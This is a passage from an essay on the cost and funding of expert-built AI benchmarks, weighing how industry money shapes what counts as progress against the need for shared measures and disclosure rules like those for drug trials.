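Expert judgment is becoming the scarcest part of evaluation, because fewer and fewer people can write a question that the best models fail or tell a good answer from a plausible one. It is also expensive. If three experts each spend an hour comparing a model's work on each of a benchmark's 220 professional tasks, at $100 an hour, testing one model costs $66,000. A large developer can pay that for every version it trains, but a university department or a small regulator usually can't. As a result, the companies whose models are being tested hire many of the experts and decide which work is worth evaluating.

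Johnson argues that defining general intelligence by economic value favours productivity over ethical judgment, care, responsibility and social knowledge. Companies have much more reason to pay for tests of spreadsheet and software work, which they can sell, than for a test of whether a model gives good advice to someone who is grieving. Who pays for the tests therefore affects what counts as progress, because leaderboards show rapid gains in the skills that someone paid to measure.

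The practical reply is that buyers, regulators and researchers need common measures, and flawed ones are better than none. Without them, a hospital choosing between two models would have to rely on the sellers' demonstrations alone. Shared tests also help small developers, who can show that their model is as good as a famous one without an advertising budget. The tests can restrain large developers too. Astra's 62.7 percent is public because an outside foundation ran its own test and published both results, including the one OpenAI left out of its headline.

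Industry money may also be the only way to pay for the most demanding tests. Drug companies fund most trials of their own drugs and, in response, they are required to register trials in advance and report the results. AI developers could accept similar conditions by disclosing the funding before experts agree to take part, letting a separate organisation hold the answers, and committing to publish the score before they know what it is. The mathematicians' complaint was about disclosure, and Epoch's separate set of problems met part of the condition that another organisation hold the answers.
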